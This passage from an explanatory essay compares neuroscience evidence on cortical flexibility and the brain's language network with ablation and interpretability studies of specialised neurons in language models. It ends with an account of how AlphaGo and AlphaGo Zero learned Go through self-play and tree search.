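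The researchers then damaged parts of the brain to find out which ones the ferrets were using. Damaging the normal visual relay made little difference. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that damaging the rewired auditory cortex eliminated the responses to light but not those to sound.

Makin and Krakauer nevertheless doubt that the auditory cortex changed its function. They use "reorganisation" only when an area takes on a kind of computation it couldn't perform before. In their view, auditory and visual cortex already process signals in much the same way, so the surgery only gave an existing process new input. Nobody knows whether visual signals would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and is built differently.

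This is a fair objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can do anything, but a weaker one to a general learning method, because an operation that works on both sights and sounds is close to what Mountcastle proposed, at least for the sensory areas.

### Language in the "visual" cortex of people born blind

Language differs from vision more than hearing does, so a visual area that processes sentences would be more surprising than the ferret results. Earlier studies had found activity in the visual cortex of blind people while they read Braille or thought of words, but that activity could have come from touch, sound or effort rather than language.

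Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, designed an experiment to separate language from effort. Eleven people blind from birth and 17 sighted people lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. They heard a seven-second recording and then had to decide whether a particular word or sound had been in it. There were five kinds of recording:

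| Recording | Grammatical structure | Real content words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes | 82% |
| Sentences with invented nouns, verbs and adjectives | yes | no | 80% |
| Lists of words | no | yes | 80% |
| Lists of invented words | no | no | 72% |
| Speech played backwards | no | no | 76% |

Sentences were the easiest to remember, so an area that responded only to effort should have responded least to them. In the blind group, parts of the left visual cortex responded more to recordings with grammatical structure and more to recordings with real words, as the language areas of sighted people did. A region of the right visual cortex also responded to sound, but its response didn't differ among the five kinds of recording, so the effect in the left visual cortex was not a general response to sound.

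*A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny et al., 2011) found that visual areas responded more to sentences than to backward speech only in people blind from birth, not in those who lost their sight later.

Activity in a brain area doesn't by itself show that people need that area to use language. Better evidence comes from magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the cortex. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, pulses to the back of the head make people born blind worse at thinking of a verb to match a noun, and most of their mistakes concern meaning. Makin and Krakauer caution that the effect of the pulses can spread to other areas. They also suggest that everyone's visual cortex receives weak non-visual signals, which blindness amplifies.

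Amplification of existing signals would explain a response to touch or sound more easily than a response to grammar. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in their review of the debate, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*. They consider Makin and Krakauer's strict definition of reorganisation reasonable, but think that amplification is not enough to explain why some visual areas in blind people respond selectively to particular mental tasks, such as language or mathematics, or respond more as the tasks get harder.

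It is less clear what the visual cortex contributes to language. Its early areas carry little information about fine differences in word meaning. They also follow the rhythm of intelligible speech, which *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* interprets as a sign that their role is partly sensory. Bedny and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show that visual cortex can do everything the usual language areas do. In the blind participants, those areas were in the usual places and responded as usual, so the visual cortex had joined the language system without replacing any of it.

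### When the left hemisphere is damaged early

In most people, language depends mainly on the left half of the brain. Adults who suffer severe damage there often lose much of their language. Children who suffer similar damage very early can do far better, and some grow up with language in the normal range.

In children who had a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth, brain scans show that the frontal areas that respond to language are on the right, mirroring their usual position. Makin and Krakauer also describe a person who was born without a left temporal lobe (the part of the brain beside the ear) and whose language areas are all on the right. So a child can learn to talk without the usual left-hemisphere areas.

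But these cases don't show that any brain tissue can learn language. Language moved to the areas most like the missing ones, which already help with language in healthy people. A small number of healthy people even process language mainly in the right hemisphere. Damage to the right hemisphere around birth can also delay or impair language, which suggests that both hemispheres normally take part in learning it.

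Most babies who have such strokes also have lasting difficulties with movement, thinking or behaviour. If all parts of the young cortex were interchangeable, healthy areas should take over more often than they do. The evidence from early damage therefore supports only limited flexibility. Evolution may have provided two suitable sites for language, and the left one usually becomes dominant.

### The adult language network

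The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have made the most detailed case for specialisation. They study a network of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that work closely together whenever people use language. The network's borders differ from brain to brain, so researchers locate it separately in each person, usually by comparing scans taken while the person reads or hears sentences with scans taken during strings of invented words. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, combined data from more than 800 people to map where the network is likely to lie.

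According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev argued in 2024 that the brain's language network takes part in speaking, listening, reading and writing, but is separate from the systems for thought, perception and movement. The network responds only weakly when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* that its strong response to sentences doesn't depend on a particular task.

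The language network can have sharp borders. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* compared it with its immediate neighbours in individual brains. Meaningful sentences activated the language network more than sentences made of invented words did. In the neighbouring networks, this difference was minimal or reversed.

Unlike brain scans, studies of brain damage can show whether a person needs the language network to reason. Scientific American describes stroke patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, who could still do arithmetic and play chess, which shows that reasoning can survive that loss.

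These patients learned arithmetic and chess while their language was intact, so their cases don't show that anyone could learn engineering without language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that aphasia may break the links between language and sounds or mouth movements and leave an inner grammar untouched. If so, that grammar could still be helping the patients think.

### What may be inherited and what is learned

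The existence of a specialised language network is only weak evidence that it evolved for language, even though it lies in much the same place in speakers of English and Mandarin and in users of sign languages. Literate adults also process writing with this network, yet people invented writing only a few thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have prepared a brain area for it. Years of practice can evidently give a brain area a function it didn't evolve for.

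The same problem affects an experiment that supporters of universal grammar often cite. Musso and colleagues taught German volunteers real and impossible grammatical rules and scanned their brains. The volunteers learned both kinds about equally well, but the real rules activated Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, while the impossible rules relied on areas for general problem-solving. Broca's area could have an inborn preference for human grammar, but the volunteers' decades of using a human language could have produced the same preference.

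Genetics once seemed to offer more direct evidence. In one British family, known as KE, a severe language difficulty passed from parent to child. Researchers traced it to a defect in a single gene, FoxP2, which newspapers called the language gene. But affected members of the family also had trouble coordinating the face and mouth, and their average IQ was 75, compared with 86 for their unaffected relatives. FoxP2 matters for language but does not specify grammar, and it also plays a part in the development of the heart, lungs and digestive system.

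The brain's flexibility doesn't show that it starts as a blank slate, an idea that Chomsky's opponents reject too. The philosophers Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, argue that this flexibility doesn't undermine the case for inborn ideas.

The brains of blind people show evidence of inherited structure. In sighted people, neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and the connections between visual areas follow this map. Xiao and colleagues report that much of this pattern is present in people who have been blind from an early age, and even in people born without eyes, so visual experience can't have created it.

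Genes could set a brain area's location, its long-distance connections and the period when it learns most easily, while its content is learned. Suppose genes connect a patch of the left temporal lobe to areas for hearing and areas that control the mouth. Almost every child hears people talk and tries to answer them, so a general learning rule would turn that patch into a language area in almost every child, even if no gene contained a rule of grammar.

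The same account can explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds to language. This cortex receives no signals from the eyes, but it still has connections with the frontal lobes. Bedny and colleagues found that when participants were resting, activity in the language-sensitive visual areas of blind people rose and fell with activity in the frontal language areas more closely than in sighted people. Its link with activity in the auditory cortex was no stronger than in sighted people. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* (2019) attributes the visual cortex's role in language to Hebbian learning, a general rule by which connections grow stronger between cells that are active together.

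This account is plausible, but it doesn't rule out inborn knowledge of grammar. Bedny and colleagues didn't test separately for the ability to build phrases inside other phrases, which some linguists consider the core of human language. That ability might still need special circuits that experience can't create.

### Objections to the universal learning machine

Cannell draws a stronger conclusion, calling the ferret experiments and two other findings decisive against evolved modules, at least in the cortex. The other findings are that blind people can learn to use a device that turns images into patterns on the tongue, and that some find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. A commenter, V_V, replied at length, and their exchange covers most of the main objections.

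V_V suggested that the brain might be sending the unusual signals on to its ordinary specialised areas, which were still intact. The damage experiment is good evidence against this in ferrets, because they stopped responding to the lights when they lost the rewired auditory cortex. The evidence from people is less direct, since it comes mostly from brain scans.

Another objection is that specialised areas appear in the same places in different people, and even in different species. If engineers train an artificial network several times from different random weights, its units specialise differently each time. A brain made of interchangeable parts should vary in the same way. Cannell replied that the parts can all learn the same things, but their location still matters. The visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and every other function also has a best location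 because long connections take up space and delay signals.

This reply works well for the senses but less well for language. The two halves of the brain are close to mirror images and have similar connections, yet language usually develops on the left. Some inherited difference between the halves, perhaps a small one, must favor that side. Cannell's theory allows for such a difference as part of the brain's rough plan, but the more of these differences it has to include, the closer it comes to the view he rejects.

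V_V also asked why brain damage can cause lasting, specific problems, such as an inability to recognise faces, if other areas can learn the same job. Cannell compared the damage to destroying a computer chip, which also destroys the software on it, whether that software was learned or inborn. This comparison explains why the ability disappears, but not why it often fails to return. Cannell said that people do relearn abilities after serious damage, and many stroke patients recover to some extent. But the poor outcomes of many strokes around birth, when the brain should be at its most flexible, suggest that he overstates how freely one area can replace another.

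Newborn animals pose a different problem for the general-learning view. A foal can walk, run and follow its mother within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned these skills by practice. Cannell attributed them to inborn circuits in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain. He cited experiments in which rabbits could still move fairly well after losing their cortex, while large primates depended on theirs almost completely. V_V answered that the experiments show only how much each species relies on its cortex, not that the cortex learns everything it does. Inborn brainstem circuits could explain the foal's skills, but the claim of universal learning would then apply to only one part of the brain.

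The last disagreement was about artificial neural networks, which had recently mastered image recognition and Atari games. Cannell took their success as indirect support for the general-learning view, because it showed how a simple learning rule could produce specialised circuits. V_V replied that there was no clear evidence that the brain uses anything like back-propagation, and that people learn from far fewer examples, which suggests stronger inborn preferences. Cannell agreed that ordinary back-propagation is biologically implausible and pointed to a possible substitute. Language models have since made his point about simple learning rules much stronger, but V_V's objection about data remains, because the models still need far more words than a child does.

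Researchers can run experiments on an artificial network that they can't run on people. They can train the same network several times to see whether language ends up in the same place, and remove its parts one by one to find out what each does.

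## Specialised parts that form inside a trained language model

A standard transformer is a stack of layers that all have the same design, and engineers don't reserve any of them for grammar, arithmetic or guessing what people feel. If a trained model has one group of neurons for grammar and another for arithmetic, the division must have formed during training. Researchers look for such groups by disabling small parts of a model and checking which abilities suffer, much as neurologists learn about the brain from the abilities people lose after strokes.

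### Finding units and switching them off

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the test that neuroscientists use to locate a person's language areas:

1. They gave a model 240 sentences of twelve words each and 240 strings of twelve invented words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND".
2. They recorded how strongly each unit responded. A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next, and a Llama model with 32 layers has 131,072 of them.
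3. They picked the 1% of units that most clearly responded more to sentences than to invented words.
4. They set those units to zero, which is one form of ablation, and tested the model again. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units chosen at random.

Mistral-7B, an open model, normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so when researchers zeroed random units, but wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when they zeroed its language units. Across ten models, zeroing language units clearly lowered scores on grammar and other language tests, even when as few as 0.125% of all units were zeroed, while zeroing random units made little difference. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

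Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. A few units in such models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing them less precisely can ruin a model's output. A search for large differences in response is likely to pick them out, so the garbled text may come from damage to the whole model rather than to its grammar. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to check that the model keeps its other abilities.

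The method has worked less well for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social reasoning in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried again with 16 models of up to 90 billion weights in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They looked for social units by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and for mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing the selected units did no more damage than zeroing random ones. Zeroing the mathematical units even harmed performance on the social tasks more than zeroing the social units did. The comparison may have picked the wrong units because it used so few examples, but a strong response to a task is evidently a poor guide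 to whether a unit helps to solve it.

### Four abilities in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues instead chose neurons by their effect on the model's answer. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, each of these abilities draws on a different brain network.

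Every question came in two versions with different answers. For example, "86 + 15" became "86 + 16", and "Ali just won the competition" became "Ali just lost the competition", followed by a question about how Ali feels. The researchers then estimated the influence of each neuron *i*:

influenceᵢ = (*z*ᵢ,original − *z*ᵢ,altered) × ∂*M*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the neuron's activity, and *M* measures how strongly the model prefers the original question's answer to the altered question's answer. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the model's preference for "are" over "is", the neuron's influence is 1. A neuron that detects the plural but has no effect on the verb has an influence of 0.

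For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the most influence, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks that tested the same ability and 3.0% for tasks that tested different ones, which means the two lists shared about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. Lists drawn at random would share only about 0.1%, so even very different tasks have some influential neurons in common.

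A computer program grouped the tasks by their shared neurons, without labels for the ability each one tested, and its groups nearly matched the four abilities. Groups based on the wording of the questions matched much less closely.

The researchers then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 combinations. To disable a neuron, they gave it the activity it would have had on the altered question rather than setting it to zero, which kept it within its normal range. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks tested the same ability, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

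| Ability whose neurons were disabled | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks for the same ability (points) | Drop on tasks for other abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference also appeared in free writing when Han and colleagues asked one model how several days in a hot car would change a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When it lacked its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

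This is the best evidence so far that language models develop separate parts for separate abilities, but the averages make the separation look sharper than it is. The result for social reasoning could be due to chance. The substituted activity also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, in addition to removing a neuron's contribution. When the researchers set the neurons to zero in one model, accuracy on the same ability fell by only 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Accuracy on other abilities still fell less, by at most 0.7 points.

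The separation also shrank when the researchers counted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. The overlap was then 14.1% within an ability and 10.2% between abilities. The most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while many weaker ones help with several abilities.

As a check, Han and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2, which can do most of the grammar tasks but almost none of the reasoning. The neurons it used for language were distinct from those it used for everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not have distinct neurons. The researchers conclude that the four-way pattern comes from solving the tasks, not from the questions themselves. However, GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, so the procedure had little reasoning to detect.

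The tasks fell into similar groups in all six large models, so the division is not an accident of one training run. In each model, the neurons for different kinds of reasoning lay in the same middle and late layers, while language neurons also appeared in the early layers.

One explanation for specialised areas in the brain is that they save energy by keeping fewer cells active at a time. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and arithmetic, a change to the weights that improved one could spoil the other. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training networks with more or less interference.

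### Is there one part for grammar?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes two language skills. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as word endings and agreement. Functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. According to Hanna and colleagues, the paper proposes that models might improve at functional competence if they separated the two skills, as the brain does.

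Hanna and colleagues tested whether models already do so. In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they found the circuit for each of ten tasks, which is a small set of connections that can do the task almost by itself. They ranked the connections by estimated effect, then kept as few as they could while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance. All the other connections carried signals from an altered question.

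The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. This is evidence against a single grammar region, which should make circuits for formal tasks overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest.

The researchers then used the circuit for one task to perform another, and scored the result as

*F* = (*m*꜀ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

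where *m* is the whole model's performance, *m*꜀ is the circuit's, and *m*₀ is the performance when every connection carries signals from the altered question. A score of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does as well as the whole model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal and a functional task. These scores are low, yet they were enough to put all five formal tasks in a group of their own. The grouping was clearer still when the researchers built circuits from single neurons.

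Hanna and colleagues trust the second measure more because it gives more weight to important connections. The importance of the parts counted may also explain why their overlap results differ so much from those of Han and colleagues, who counted only the most influential 0.1% of neurons. A circuit that preserves 85% of performance has to include many less influential parts, which Han and colleagues found to be less specialised. The two studies also used models of very different sizes.

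A small part of a language model can handle a single rule of grammar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of agreement depend on the same units. But agreement is only a small part of grammar, and the circuits for other formal tasks have much less in common.

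### Damaging grammar without damaging meaning

People with Broca's aphasia speak in broken, ungrammatical phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a language model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, damaging the grammar part should produce text like Broca's speech, and damaging the meaning part should produce text like Wernicke's.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), an October study, describes an attempt to produce both patterns in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then disabled attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between words, until the classifier classified a model's own story as a particular kind of aphasia. With 101 heads disabled, one Llama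 model began its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, but many of the same heads caused both patterns. In a typical model, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the other, about three times as many as expected by chance. Disabling a single head usually made the story more like both kinds of aphasia.

The damage was also less specific than it first appeared. On new prompts, the damaged models' language was still poor, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended kind of aphasia. The models also became worse at questions about world history and general facts, where the probability they gave to the right answer typically fell by more than half.

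These findings are evidence against separate sets of attention heads for grammar and meaning. They are weaker evidence about whether language is separate from reasoning, and brain scans haven't reliably separated grammar from meaning within the human language network either. The search also selected each set of heads for its effect on one answer, so it may have found heads that easily change that answer rather than a stable part of the model.

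Two functions can use the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose one neuron's activity is *g* + *m* and another's is *g* − *m*, where *g* reflects grammar and *m* reflects meaning. Disabling either neuron affects both functions. But the two activities add up to 2*g*, so removing only their sum removes the grammar signal and leaves the meaning signal intact.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations by looking for a double dissociation, in which one intervention harms one task but spares another, and a second intervention does the reverse. They trained small networks on 11 tasks and compared two of the tasks that have nothing in common. One was to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and the other was to report the stronger of two signals.

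The result depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. With softplus, a common activation function, the tasks used largely different neurons, and disabling these gave a double-dissociation score of 0.59. With tanh, another common one, the network also separated the tasks, but by combinations of neurons (a score of 0.47) rather than by single neurons (0.00).

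Saha and colleagues report that grammar and meaning can also be separated in language models, even though the same neurons serve both. They trained a mathematical transformation to split a model's internal activity into a grammar part and a meaning part. The sentences closest to a given sentence should share its structure in the grammar part and be paraphrases of it in the meaning part. This test shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but it is weaker evidence that the model processes them separately.

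### How many jobs one neuron has

Counting shared neurons makes more sense if each neuron has a clear function. For years many researchers doubted that neurons do, because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts.

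In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his finding that the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He blames the network's design for much of the remaining confusion. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data.

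Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the top models is still not understood.

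In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result doesn't show how often a neuron does different jobs at different times. They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact.

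One neuron in their study adds the name "John" when a Llama model is naming either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the person who wrote the fourth Gospel. This single function is useful in both computing and religion, so a neuron can be easy to understand without belonging to a module for one subject.

Only a small share of neurons seems to matter at any moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in one mixture-of-experts model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that extended the test to 23 models, reports that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the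 number needed rose about twentyfold. Tracing everything a larger model does for a single token is therefore more work, even though the model is more selective.

### Learned parts and built-in parts

The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found all belong to models that began as a single network, with one set of weights and no part reserved for any subject. Specialisation that forms during training is compatible with a single general-purpose learner. A built-in module, by contrast, is a part that engineers or evolution set aside for a domain before learning began. Finding specialised neurons in a trained model doesn't show whether they were built in or formed during learning, and the same is true of specialised areas in an adult brain. Engineers know the answer for language models because they have the original design.

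A network's general design can still favour specialised neurons without determining what they specialise in. Saha and colleagues compared two kinds of network that learned the same tasks, but only one developed separate neurons for each task, because of a design choice unrelated to either.

It would count against the view that training creates real parts if disabling a model's grammar neurons harmed arithmetic as much as grammar, or if the neurons for an ability changed completely when the wording did. The aphasia study found something close to the second result, since the specific effects of its sets of attention heads disappeared on new prompts. Han and colleagues found the opposite for arithmetic, which used many of the same neurons whether the problems were in digits or in words. It would also count against the view if the groups were already present in an untrained network, because the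 network's design would then have created them.

In Han and colleagues' study, models without built-in modules for separate abilities averaged between 81% and 85% on each of the four abilities, so such modules were not necessary for those tasks. The tasks were short, however, and longer work, such as designing a machine, might require them.

A more modest claim is that built-in modules help. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same data with the same computing power, one with built-in modules and one without. If the network without them learned just as well, the claim would be much weaker. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model whose developers had trained its experts to specialise as brain networks do. The model reasoned about as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that modules help a network learn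 better.

The strongest evidence against a single general learner would be a domain where ordinary networks lagged behind, however much training they received, until engineers added a part designed for that domain.

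## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: one learning method, a separate network for each game

For decades, board games seemed to need specialized programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand, and so did the strongest chess programs of the next twenty years. These formulas combined piece counts, king safety and many other features, and a fast search applied them to millions of positions a second. Adapting such a program to another game took a great deal of human work.

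The approach failed in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published four programs that learned to judge positions for themselves, each relying on less human knowledge than the one before.

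### AlphaGo started from human games

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Its developers trained convolutional networks in three stages (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In the first, a policy network learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in games that people had played online. It predicted the expert's move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. In the second, the network played against older versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the winning side's moves more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the first-stage network, which had only learned to imitate people.

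In the last stage, a value network learned to predict the winner from a position. It failed at first because its training data consisted of complete human games, in which neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. The network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The developers fixed this by having the policy network play itself and training the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game.

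During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible moves. It also used a faster, cruder policy to play each promising position out to the end, and averaged the outcome with the value network's estimate. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, a stronger version, now known as AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

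Human knowledge still entered AlphaGo through the expert games and hand-made descriptions of each position. Unexpectedly, the network that imitated people worked better inside the search than the stronger network that had trained against itself. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's successor never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and learned entirely through self-play. A single network does the work of the earlier policy and value networks. Given a position, it outputs a list **p** with a probability for every move, and a value *v* between −1 (the player to move will surely lose) and 1 (that player will surely win). Training repeats four steps:

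1. In each position, a tree search uses the network to look ahead, and produces a better list of move probabilities, **π**.
2. The program picks a move according to **π**, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. It stores every position together with **π** and the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that **p** moves closer to **π**, and *v* closer to *z*. The new network then guides the next games.

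The cycle works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network learns to imitate those moves. As its guesses improve, the search that starts from them finds still better moves. Training the value estimates on the results of finished games keeps them based on who wins.

### How the search chooses a move to explore

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet evaluated. At every step along the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest score:

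score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the position, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move *a*. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum counts visits to all moves *b* from *s*, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. *Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well so far, while the rest of the formula is higher for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

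Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the search has tried only two moves, 13 times in all:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.50 + 0.2 × √13 / 11 ≈ 0.57 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.40 + 0.6 × √13 / 4 ≈ 0.94 |

Move A has the better average, but the search explores B next because the network assigned B a high probability and the search has rarely visited it. Each visit shrinks B's bonus. If B's average stays at 0.40, A has the higher score again after 12 more visits to B.

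When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the search updates the average and visit count of every move that led there. After the last simulation, the visit counts determine **π**. If the search in the example stopped at 13 visits, probabilities proportional to the visit counts would be 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts, which kept the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move.

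The weights then change to reduce this loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *λ*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, this term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's probability for each move, *p*ₐ, with the search's probability, *π*ₐ. It resembles the pretraining loss of a language model, except that the target is a spread of probabilities instead of one correct token. If the search gives two moves 0.7 and 0.3 and the network gives them 0.5 each, the term is 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network matches the search. The last term, in which *θ* stands for all the weights and *λ* is a small constant, penalises large weights to discourage memorising, and like the other two terms it contains nothing specific to Go.

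### What the program learned without human games

In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. Within 70 hours it was fighting several complicated battles across the board at once. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that no one had known. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

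The version trained for three days beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design, but it started from human games and received hand-made features. The match suggests that human knowledge had become a handicap, though it can't show whether the games or the features caused this.

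In another comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design only to imitate people. It correctly predicted 54% of professional moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training.

The researchers compared one network that both predicted moves and judged positions with two separate networks trained on the same games. The single network predicted moves slightly less well but judged positions better, and it raised the program's playing strength by about 600 Elo points. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Silver and colleagues credit part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to the shared internal representation the network had to learn to do both jobs. Choosing a move and judging a position are closely related skills, however, so the result is weak evidence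 on whether abilities as different as chess and grammar can share a network.

Another finding supports the case for built-in machinery. When AlphaGo Zero's network chose moves without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. People wrote the search procedure, and training never changed it. Go is therefore close to being a domain where an ordinary network lags until engineers add a part. But nobody has shown that the network would still lag with unlimited training, and the search procedure wasn't made only for Go.

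### The same method in chess and shogi

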